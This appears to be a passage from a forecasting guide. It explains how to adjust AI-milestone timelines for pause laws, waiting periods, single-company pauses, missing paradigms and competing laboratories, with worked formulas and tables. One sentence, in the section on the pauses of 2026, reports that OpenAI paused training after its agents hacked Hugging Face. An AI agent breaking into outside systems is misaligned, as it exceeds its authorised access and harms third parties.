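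The EU AI Act applies to the second row. It requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can order a model off the European market. But the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. It could therefore delay Europeans' access to a capability without delaying its arrival in a Californian laboratory.

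Weak enforcement would reduce even these small effects. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doubts anyone could specify them in a way that a determined company would find hard to game. He says Anthropic has already written one framework to satisfy California's law and kept another as its real policy.

A single bill can contain powers from several rows, and a forecaster should adjust for each power separately. For example, Anthropic's proposed federal framework, as The Decoder describes it, would require a risk report every six months and notice of serious security incidents within 15 days, and would let the authorities block risky models. The reports would cause almost no delay. The effect of the blocking power would depend on how often officials used it and whether they could block a model before its developer had trained it.

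### Measure the pauses of 2026

The longest delay of the year affected only release. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June, and that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, thought this had probably lost it a significant part of a lead of several months. The delay adds four months to a forecast of public access but does not change a forecast of when the capability first existed, because the model already existed in February.

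Kahn (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI also paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. The two pauses probably overlapped, so adding their lengths would overstate the time lost.

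Anthropic then postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. The company moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expects them to make up for some of the delay, but far from all of it.

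A six-week postponement by one company may barely delay a milestone. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. He thinks this is slightly too low, but even a week would be only a sixth of the announced delay. One likely reason is that researchers keep improving their methods while the big run waits, so the run can use better methods when it starts in January. Amodei called the same delay "very substantial", as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports, but he was thinking of Anthropic's position in a close race, and its next model could be six weeks late even if the world's first Superhuman AI Researcher is barely delayed.

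Outsiders can't confirm any of this because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month". That makes the delay more credible, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The October filing and the November announcement describe the same delay, so a forecaster who added both would count it twice.

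Anthropic also adopted a smaller rule that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, although safety and security work may go ahead. Lifland estimates that following this rule throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two weeks, several times the delay that the six-week postponement would cause. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, so a forecaster should allow for the chance that Anthropic drops them.

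### Calculate a wait that recurs with every model

On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for American legislation. Three concern risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators. The other two would deliberately slow development, and one of them is a legal version of Anthropic's 14-day rule. In the passage Lifland quotes, Amodei suggests a waiting period "set at perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. During that period, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models.

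The delay recurs with each generation of models, so it stretches the remaining time. If *g* is the number of days between generations without the rule, *w* is the wait, and all progress stops during the wait, then

stretch factor = 1 + *w* ÷ *g*

If a new generation arrives every 120 days, a 14-day wait per generation adds 14/120, or about 12%, to the remaining time. A 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range, adds about 63%. A milestone four generations away would then take 536 days with the shorter wait or 780 with the longer one, instead of 480.

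These percentages are upper limits, because progress doesn't stop during the wait. Researchers can still use the previous model, run experiments and build data centres. To allow for this, let *f* be the share of normal progress that the company loses while it waits:

stretch factor = 1 + *f* × *w* ÷ *g*

The AI Futures Project estimates that AI currently makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which gives a rough value for *f*. A company that lost all help from AI would fall to 1/1.7, or 59%, of its usual speed, so *f* would be 41%. A 75-day wait would then add 26% to the remaining time, and a 14-day wait would add 5%. The real loss today should be smaller, since the company keeps its older AI systems.

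Lifland's modelling gives delays well below the upper limit. He assumed, generously, that a 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement. The median delay was about two months for a Superhuman AI Researcher and three and a half to five months for a Top-Expert-Dominating AI. For comparison, if the first milestone were eight months away, a 75-day wait that stopped all progress would delay it by five months. Lifland stresses that his medians come from very wide distributions.

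Two changes could make a fixed percentage misleading. First, if AI speeds up research until a new generation comes every 60 days, the upper limit for a 75-day wait rises from 63% to 125%. The share of progress lost, *f*, would probably rise too, because the newest model would do more of the work. The rule would therefore slow development most when it was fastest, as intended. Second, companies could respond by training fewer models with larger improvements between them. Covering the same 480 days of work in two generations instead of four would cut the total wait from 300 days to 150, although the company would lose the help of the models it skipped.

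In September Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). On Lifland's estimates, the proposed wait would gain less than half a year at its initial length. That gain is also small compared with disagreements about the baseline. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) modified the AI Futures Project's model so that AI improves more slowly at judging whether a good experimental result leads to anything of real value, a part of research judgement that is hard to measure. That assumption moved the forecast arrival of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI from June 2027 to February 2029. A forecaster with limited time should probably spend it on the baseline.

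Amodei's last principle would slow the frontier more directly. He considers limits on computing power but prefers to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Lifland prefers limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research. The two designs call for different adjustments because a threshold has no effect until a model reaches it, and then causes a delay that lasts until safety work catches up, which could take a month or many years. Amodei proposes no specific thresholds, so it makes sense to split the forecast between scenarios with short and long delays.

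A cap on computing power comes closer to stretching the whole remaining wait. In the theoretical model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A doubling time of four months would become eight, and a wait of 28 months would become 56. This result depends on the assumption that better algorithms come from experiments that need ever more computing power, which the paper acknowledges is contestable. The assumption rules out the possibility that AI systems could keep accelerating progress through better software alone, in which case a cap would cause a shorter delay.

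### Calculate a pause by one company

When only one company pauses, another may reach the milestone first. Suppose laboratory A would get there on 1 July and its nearest rival, B, on 1 September. If A loses six weeks, it still arrives first, in mid-August, and the milestone is six weeks late. If A loses six months, B arrives first and the milestone is only two months late. In general,

delay in first arrival = the smaller of A's own delay and the gap to the next laboratory

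A's own delay is how much later it reaches the milestone because of a pause. This may be much shorter than the pause it announces. If the six-week postponement makes Anthropic reach the milestone only three days later, its own delay is three days.

The gap is usually uncertain, and using its average gives too long a delay. If the gap is equally likely to be zero, two or four months and A loses three months, the possible delays in first arrival are zero, two and three months. Their average is 1.7 months, while the average gap of two months would give a delay of two. The zero also covers the case in which A was never ahead. Amodei says that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, as Freedom Bunker reports, so a year-long pause by one of them might delay the milestone by only a few months. (How many laboratories are competing affects the gap too, and needs its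 own adjustment.)

The same calculation works for countries. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's warning that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that lead at six to seven months. If Chinese projects kept to their original schedule, a halt that set American companies back a full year would delay the first arrival anywhere by only six or seven months.

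But the gap may not be fixed. Chinese laboratories save time by following American ones, for example by training on the outputs of American models or adopting techniques that others have already proved. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If a one-year American halt left them with nothing new to follow, they would slow down too, and the delay could approach a full year, though it probably wouldn't reach it because they would keep what they had already learned. Nine or ten months seems a reasonable central guess.

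A company that pauses alone is also under pressure to resume. Rodriguez notes that each week of restraint gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers, and that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. But Anthropic says it will extend its postponement if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. A forecaster should therefore give the length of an announced pause as a range.

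### Allow for catch-up after a pause

Development may run faster than usual after a pause ends. If a government bans large training runs for a year but chip factories keep working, companies will have far more chips when the ban ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a restriction on training leads to rapid progress later only if progress can return most of the way to where it would have been, and either the restriction ends suddenly or companies find a way around it.

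Suppose all progress stops for 12 months and then runs at 1.5 times its normal speed until it has caught up. A milestone that needed 12 more months of normal work when the pause began arrives after the 12-month pause and eight months of faster work, which makes it eight months late. A milestone that needed 24 months of work arrives four months late, and one that needed 36 months arrives on time. The pause therefore moves the early dates in a baseline more than the late ones, which neither a shift nor a stretch would do.

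Gradual limits should produce less of a rebound. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof prefers caps that rise over time and warns that a pause ending before the most dangerous period may not lengthen that period and could even shorten it. A forecaster who expects a pause should therefore also ask what companies will be allowed to keep building during it, since that largely determines how much of the delay remains afterward.

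### Turn a chance of legislation into a delay

To include a possible law, a forecaster needs the chance that it passes, the date it takes effect, and the delay it causes if the milestone has not arrived by then. The average delay is the product of three numbers:

average delay = chance of the law × chance the milestone is still to come when the law starts × length of the delay

In the running example, the baseline runs from the start of 2027 and has its median at the start of 2030. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a law that stops progress for one year, with no catch-up afterwards. The table shows how much the law's start date matters.

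| Law takes effect | Chance the milestone is still to come | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2028 | 90% | 3.2 months |
| Start of 2029 | 68% | 2.5 months |
| October 2029 | 54% | 1.9 months |
| Start of 2030 | 50% | 1.8 months |

The table's October 2029 date comes from adding 34 months to December 2026. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* notes that California took that long after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 to pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, in September 2025. One law is a very small reference class. A crisis could produce a faster response, but a binding limit on training would face more opposition than a duty to publish reports.

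To find how far each percentile moves, the forecaster needs to build the mixture, because the average delay isn't enough to work it out. For the law that starts in 2029, the chance of arrival by the start of 2030 is 0.7 × 50% in the world without the law plus 0.3 × 32% in the world with it. The second figure is lower because nothing can arrive during the pause year. The total is about 45%, down from 50%. The 10th percentile stays at the start of 2028, before the law begins, while the median and the 90th percentile each move about four months later. The median moves by more than the average delay because the average includes early arrivals that happen before the law begins.

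The 30% in this example is illustrative, and the evidence for a real figure is mixed. Two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to Rodriguez, and the heads of several leading companies supported Amodei's first call for a slower pace in September. But according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes requirements for independent audits as slowly taking shape in state laws, White House agreements and Congress. Audits alone would hardly change when a capability arrives. The formula therefore uses only the probability of a law that delays the milestone, which may be low even if some AI law is likely.

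Fast progress can also make a law more likely. In November, alarm spread among AI safety researchers within days of METR's report on Anthropic. Fist, Khan and colleagues worry in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that disruption from AI could provoke a political backlash and poorly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. Suppose the milestone is equally likely to be one year away or five, and the chance of a one-year pause is 40% if it is near and 10% if it is far. A forecaster who used the average chance of 25% would add an expected three months to each date. Using the separate chances instead adds an expected 4.8 months to the near date and 1.2 months to the far one.

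But fast progress also leaves less time to pass a law. If the milestone is a year away and a law takes three, public alarm makes little difference, and the 40% in the example might be nearer 5%. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecast might give a Superhuman AI Researcher a 75% chance of arriving before 2028. For that person, a 30% chance of a year-long pause starting on 1 January 2028 adds an average of only 0.9 months. With a baseline that early, most of the adjustment should come from the chance of an executive order or an agreement between companies, since either could take effect much sooner than a statute.

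## Adjust for the chance that a new method is needed

Laboratories could scale up their present methods for years and still miss a milestone, even if nobody slows development down. They now train a large language model on a huge body of text, then improve it by reinforcement learning, and use more computing power for each generation. A forecaster who extends a trend to get a baseline date assumes that these methods will keep working until the milestone arrives. If the milestone needs something that scaling can't supply, its date also depends on when somebody finds a new method.

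Only a *paradigm shift*, a change in the basic method of building AI systems, justifies this adjustment, because the baseline already includes improvements of the usual size. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on a 2020 forecast, cites an estimate that such improvements to algorithms roughly triple training efficiency each year.

### Ask what the milestone requires

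The two most plausible gaps are continual learning and data efficiency. Stanford's AI100 study defines *continual learning* as learning a sequence of tasks, each met only once, by using earlier knowledge without destroying it. People do this in any new job. A language model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, normally stay fixed after training, so it learns nothing lasting from a day's work. If its developer keeps training it on new material, it tends to lose old skills, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Data efficiency* means learning from few examples. People can often pick up a new game in a handful of tries, while a model may need thousands.

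The chance that a new method is needed is close to zero for the milestone "an AI writes a very large program that passes a given set of tests". Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of only about four. On randomly selected jobs inside AI companies, horizons are a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks. The chance that a new method is needed is much higher for a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which has to beat experts at virtually everything, including skills they learn over years of practice.

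The Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher lie in between. Kokotajlo, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), is not sure that automating AI research requires either continual learning or human-level data efficiency. A model that can manage a huge store of files, and whose developer updates its weights regularly, might not need to learn continually as humans do. Pooling lessons from every deployed copy might make up for the model needing more data than a person does.

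In a related point about long projects, Astral Codex Ten suggests that many employees of AI laboratories may stay for less than a year. If so, a series of people can do valuable work by each handing over to the next. But each of them learns a great deal in those months, so the comparison shows that workers can manage without a long memory, not that they can manage without learning.

In the running example, the system has to remember its decisions and learn its client's preferences over a month. Good notes might be enough for this, so a 10% to 30% chance that the milestone needs a new method seems reasonable.

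### Calculate the two worlds

Let *p* be the chance that the milestone needs a new method. Then

- with probability 1 − *p*, arrival = the scaling date
- with probability *p*, arrival = the later of the scaling date and (the discovery date + the development time)

The second line takes the later date because in that world the milestone needs both enough scale and the new method. Let *F* be the chance that scaling has gone far enough by some date, and *G* the chance that someone has found and developed the method by then. If the two are independent,

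chance of arrival by that date = *F* × [1 − *p* × (1 − *G*)]

The part in square brackets is the chance that no necessary method is still missing.

Suppose *p* is 30%, the hazard rate for discovery is 10% a year from the start of 2027, and development takes two years. By the start of 2031, the baseline gives *F* = 63%. For the method to be ready by then, somebody must have found it in 2027 or 2028, which has a chance of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. The chance of arrival by the start of 2031 is 0.63 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.81), or 48%, and the median is March 2031. The table gives the results for other values, all with two years of development.

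| Chance that the milestone needs a new method | Yearly chance of discovery | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (baseline) | – | start of 2028 | start of 2030 | start of 2036 |
| 10% | 10% | late January 2028 | spring 2030 | early 2038 |
| 30% | 20% | March 2028 | late 2030 | early 2038 |
| 30% | 10% | March 2028 | March 2031 | spring 2042 |
| 60% | 10% | September 2028 | spring 2033 | early 2047 |

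This adjustment moves the late end of the forecast much further than the median. With *p* at 30% and a 10% yearly chance of discovery, the median moves about 15 months later and the 90th percentile more than six years later. Most early arrivals are cases where scaling is enough. By 2042 scaling has almost certainly gone far enough, and in about three quarters of the outcomes where the milestone still hasn't arrived, it needs a method that nobody has found or finished developing. Even a 10% chance of needing a new method moves the 90th percentile by two years, but the median by only four months.

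### Estimate the chance that something is missing

The most quoted survey on this question comes from a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which surveyed 475 AI researchers. As Machine Learning Times quotes the report, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means an AI that can do almost everything people can.)

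That 76% is a share of people, not a probability, so a forecaster can't use it directly as *p*. Someone who answers "unlikely" may still give scaling a real chance. If a forecaster guesses that those respondents gave scaling a 20% chance on average and the others gave it 70%, the overall average is 32% and *p* is 68%.

For most milestones the figure should be lower still, because the question was about AGI, which is closer to a Top-Expert-Dominating AI than to an Automated Coder. According to van der Weij, 67% of respondents were academics and only 19% worked for companies, so few of them can have seen the leading laboratories' unreleased systems. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. AAAI (2025) warns that the 31% who answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI were self-selected, and the same may be true of those who answered the questions on AGI.

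The survey is also old. The shortcomings that The Decoder lists from the report include weak long-term planning, an inability to learn continuously and the lack of a structured memory for past events. Weak planning looks less serious now that METR's best measured horizon is 16 hours, but most AI systems still can't learn continuously.

Several well-known researchers think that language models lack something essential. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that scaling up language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). Gary Marcus thinks language models lack reasoning, reliability and common sense, and wants to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). In 2024, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests of reasoning on unfamiliar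 puzzles, called language models a dead end for AGI. He thought the money spent on them had set back progress by up to a decade (Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*).

Kokotajlo is unimpressed by such claims, because for ten years critics have announced limits that AI systems then overcame. But he takes continual learning and data efficiency seriously. He wouldn't be surprised if recent progress on them had covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level, but he also finds it plausible that AI will reach that level at both within a few years.

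Results from 2025 and 2026 count against the claim that language models can't reason. Raj reports in *Superintelligence is arriving* (2026) that on 21 November a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of the company's model Claude. Other mathematicians are still checking the proof, so a forecaster shouldn't rely on it yet. Scores on Chollet's own tests are firmer evidence. Voss reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one of them, ARC-AGI-3, under standard conditions, although Afifi-Sabet writes that no language model has come close to the target score on these tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness (the software that connects a model to the test) adapted to its provider. The gap between the two scores suggests that surrounding software can supply some of what a model lacks.

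Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better. Naam estimates that OpenAI's systems reach 80% success only on research tasks of about 16 minutes, and METR found that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. Both results support the complaint and are what one would expect if current methods were missing something, but neither proves that a new method is necessary, since reliability could keep improving with scale.

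LeCun's claim is harder to test. Much of the progress since 2024 came from adding reinforcement learning to language models, so he could say that it didn't come from scaling alone. A weakness of Kokotajlo's argument is that a list of limits AI has overcome leaves out those that still stand, such as continual learning, which researchers had already worked on for decades when AI100 described it in 2021.

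Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks intelligence is no longer the obstacle. According to Raj, he says the remaining gaps are know-how in particular fields, "plumbing" and experimentation. His view seems to support a very low *p*, unless the know-how gap is the continual learning problem. That may be the case if laboratories can't put know-how into training data, because people get much of it by learning on the job.

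A forecaster can also believe that a new method is needed and still expect the milestone soon. In April 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind listed continuous learning, memory and reasoning among the problems researchers still had to solve before AGI. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, in Tom's Guide, reports that by October he had shortened his AGI forecast from 3–5 years to 2–3 years. These views are consistent if he expects quick solutions. In the running example, suppose *p* is 80%, but the yearly chance of discovery is 50% and development takes one year. The median moves only seven months later, and the 90th percentile only about six weeks later. Someone with a *p* of 30% who expects slow discovery should make a much larger adjustment.

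### Estimate how long the new method would take

Past breakthroughs give a rough yearly chance of discovering a new method. Astral Codex Ten finds only two kinks in AI's measured trends, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024. The second came when labs began giving models extra computing time to work through a problem before answering. If we start counting just after the first kink, there is one breakthrough in the 16 years from 2011 to 2026. Laplace's rule adds one to the number of breakthroughs and two to the number of years, which gives 2/18, or about 11% a year.

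The essay doesn't treat the 2024 change as big enough to be a paradigm shift. Without it, the count falls to zero and the rate to 1/18, or about 6% a year. Even that may be too high, because the milestone needs one particular method and a different breakthrough may not help. If researchers have worked on continual learning for 30 years without solving it, the same rule gives 1/32, or about 3% a year. But far more people and money are now available for the search. Several laboratories are also searching at once, which needs a separate adjustment.

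Development time also varies. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in June 2017. OpenAI described GPT-3, which showed how much the design could do at large scale, about three years later, and released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost five and a half years after the transformer paper. Reasoning models took less time. In March 2022, the STaR paper showed how to train a language model on its own worked solutions, keeping only those that reached the right answer. Two and a half years later, in September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model trained by large-scale reinforcement learning.

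The starting point is partly a matter of choice. Reinforcement learning is decades older than STaR, and counting from its beginnings would give a lag of around 40 years. Both cases are also successes. A method published in 2017 that researchers still haven't gotten to work would have a longer lag, but nobody knows how long yet.

Two to five years seems a fair range. With *p* at 30% and a 10% yearly chance of discovery, using five years instead of two moves the median from March to November 2031 and the 90th percentile from 2042 to 2044. The yearly chance of discovery usually matters more, since halving it from 20% to 10% moves the 90th percentile by about four years.

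Someone may already have published the missing method. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks language models are only about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He argues that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it knows. But he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind his continual backprop algorithm. He has also co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience.

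If Sutton is right, only the development time remains. A published method that needed exactly three more years of development would delay only the arrivals that would otherwise have come before 2030. It would leave the median and the 90th percentile in the running example unchanged, because the baseline median is already three years away. The adjustment therefore depends on whether the missing piece is an unknown idea or a known one that nobody has yet made to work at scale.

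### Ask whether automated research would find it

Kokotajlo expects AI systems to help find any new methods that are needed. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, he argues that scaled-up versions of present systems could automate almost all AI research without continual learning or human-like data efficiency. That automation would greatly accelerate research, and paradigm shifts like those two would soon follow.

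This argument mostly affects the late end of a forecast. Suppose the yearly chance of discovery is 10%, and automated research would raise it to 50% after three years. The table shows how long discovery takes, excluding the time needed for development afterward.

| | Median wait for discovery | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year throughout | 6.6 years | 22 years |
| 10% a year for three years, then 50% | 3.5 years | 5.9 years |

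The argument fails if automated research itself depends on the missing method. Choosing a promising research direction takes judgement that people develop over years of seeing what works, and a system that can't learn continually may never acquire it. In METR's tests, its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

A forecaster can handle this by splitting *p*. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI needs a new method, and in a third of those cases automated research needs it too. The slow rate of discovery then applies to only 10 of those 30 percentage points, and the faster rate applies to the other 20.

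METR's report of a doubled pace at Anthropic is evidence about the size of the speed-up. According to Mother Jones, it is based on 11 weeks that four METR researchers spent at the company. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the report found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests, so its estimate mostly shows that AI is helping to improve systems of the present kind. Finding a new kind may take a different skill. Given this evidence, it seems defensible to raise the yearly chance of discovery from 10% to 15% or 20%, but raising it to 50% requires much more confidence in future systems.

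### Allow for a new method that speeds up the trend

New methods can also bring a milestone forward. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which Astral Codex Ten reviews, put the median for AGI in the 2050s. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AGI would come sooner, because either deep learning would get there quickly or, if it needed until the 2050s, researchers would find a better method first. Here the new method is a second route to the milestone, so the milestone arrives on the *earlier* of the dates when the two routes would reach it.

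This adjustment matters more when the baseline is further away. With a 10% yearly chance of discovery from 2020 and two years of development, the chance that a new method would be ready by 2053 is 96%. In the running example, the same assumptions bring the median forward by only three months, though the 90th percentile moves from the start of 2036 to late 2033. These figures overstate the effect, because they assume that every such discovery could reach the milestone alone. Astral Codex Ten concludes that Yudkowsky was basically right about the dates, although the new paradigm hasn't appeared and deep learning has produced results faster than Cotra expected.

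A less dramatic new method could change how fast the trend grows. Kokotajlo considers treating new paradigms as a yearly chance that the slope changes. For example, suppose the milestone is seven doublings away and each takes four months, so the wait is 28 months. After one year, four doublings are left. If a new method then halves the doubling time, the remaining four take eight months and the total wait is 20 months. If the doubling time instead lengthens to seven months because the last new method no longer speeds up progress, they take 28 months and the total wait is 40 months.

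At a rate of 11% a year, there is a 24% chance that a new method changes the slope within 28 months, and a 69% chance within ten years. A forecaster can run the extrapolation with and without a change, then weight the results by these chances. For a milestone two or three years away, the steady trend should still get most of the weight.

The change in 2024 shows how much the slope can affect the forecast date. In December 2025, Kokotajlo calculated that a steady exponential trend would produce an Automated Coder in 2034. When he used the four-month doubling time of the reinforcement learning era and kept his other inputs the same, he got 2030. He leaned towards expecting growth to return to its long-run average as reinforcement learning ran out of room to expand. By April 2026, new models had kept to the faster trend, and Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that he had cut his estimate of the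 doubling time from 5.5 months to four.

METR attributes most of the new acceleration in its November estimate to AI's help with research. The estimate might look like a second change of slope, because its comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, already includes most of the first change. But a forecaster who has already moved the date earlier for AI's help with research shouldn't move it again for a new method that nobody has identified.

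## Adjust for the laboratories already working on the problem

The yearly chance that somebody discovers a missing method depends on how many laboratories are looking for it. Only one laboratory needs to succeed for the milestone to arrive, so the expected date is earlier than it would be for any single laboratory. How much earlier depends mostly on whether the laboratories would fail for the same reasons.

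### Calculate the first arrival

If laboratories succeed or fail independently, and their yearly chances are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

chance that at least one succeeds within a year = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

If five laboratories each have an independent 20% chance of reaching the milestone in a given year, the chance that all five fail that year is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. The median wait is 3.1 years with one such laboratory and about seven and a half months for the first success among five.

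For periods other than a year it is easier to use a constant hazard rate *h* for each laboratory, because hazard rates add:

chance of a first arrival within *t* years = 1 − e^(−(*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ) × *t*)

average wait = 1 ÷ (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ)

A 20% yearly chance corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.223 per year. At that rate, one laboratory takes 4.5 years on average to succeed, and the first of five to succeed takes 0.9 years.

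Counting every laboratory equally can make a milestone seem closer than it is. If one laboratory has a 20% chance of reaching it this year and four small ones have 5% each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 35%, assuming independence. That is about half what it would be if all five had a 20% chance.

A constant hazard rate suits the search for an unknown idea, which might succeed next month or in ten years. It overstates how much competition shortens the wait when everyone knows what to build and the work simply takes time. Suppose each of five laboratories will need between two and four years, with every date in that range equally likely. On average, a single laboratory takes three years and the first of the five takes 2.3 years. The formula for constant hazard rates would have cut the three-year wait to a fifth, or 0.6 years.

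Economists have studied this as a race for a prize. In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Glenn Loury (1979) assumed that each firm makes one investment at the start, which sets its hazard rate, and that the first to succeed wins the whole prize. When another firm enters, the others invest less because they are less likely to win. The combined hazard rate still rises, but by less than the newcomer's own rate. Loury's result depends on firms paying up front. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde showed in 1980 that if firms pay as they go until somebody wins, a new rival makes each of them invest more. AI laboratories do some of both, so a new competitor could lead the others to invest either more or less.

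### Allow for obstacles that stop everyone

Laboratories that train similar models on similar chips can all get stuck at the same point. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an idea can't yet work for anyone, perhaps because it needs faster chips or an earlier discovery, and that otherwise each of five laboratories independently has a 40% chance of making it work this year. Each laboratory's overall chance is then 20%. The chance that at least one succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or 46%, compared with 67% if each had a fully independent 20% chance.

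A year of failure is also much more informative in this case. All five laboratories are certain to fail if the idea can't work, but there is only a 7.8% chance that they all fail if it can. Starting from even odds, the chance that the idea works drops to 0.078 ÷ (0.078 + 1), or about 7%, and the chance of a success in the following year also drops to about 7%. With independent laboratories, that second chance would have stayed at 67%.

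| Laboratories | Chance of success in a year, independent | Chance of success in a year, shared obstacle | Chance that the idea works after all fail for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 38% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% | 26% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% | 7% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% | under 1% |

Adding laboratories beyond the fifth hardly changes the forecast, so it is more useful to estimate when the obstacle might go away. If it has a 25% chance of going away each year, the chance of success in the second year is 28%, compared with 7% if it stays.

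But a laboratory may succeed without announcing it, so a year without an announcement is weaker evidence against an idea than a year of known failure. Suppose a laboratory that succeeded would have a 30% chance of keeping quiet for the rest of the year. After a silent year, there is then a 26% chance that the idea works and a 20% chance that somebody has already made it work. Laboratories do keep important systems to themselves for a while. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models whose training runs finished between July and October 2026.

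### Discount duplicated work and shared resources

Even without a common obstacle, five laboratories that run much the same experiments may be making only one or two real attempts. Richard Nelson's *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961) explains when funding several attempts at once is worthwhile. Early in a project, nobody knows which design will be best, and early work is cheap, so a sponsor can start several designs and drop the weaker ones before the expensive stage. The benefit comes from the differences between the designs. A forecaster should therefore count approaches before counting laboratories.

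A rough correction for duplicated work is to raise the number of laboratories to a power below 1. With a power of 0.5, five laboratories count as 2.2, and the chance of success in the year falls from 67% to 39%. The power is a guess, but so is leaving it out, which assumes that the laboratories duplicate none of each other's work.

Secrecy makes duplication worse, because a laboratory can't avoid a dead end if it doesn't know that another has already explored it. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's secrecy about what drives its progress, saying that publishing the details "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If he is right, secrecy slows the other laboratories and so delays the first arrival. Copying lets every laboratory start from the best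 partial result so far, but it also draws them towards the same approach, making them more likely to fail together.

Laboratories also compete for chips and staff. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

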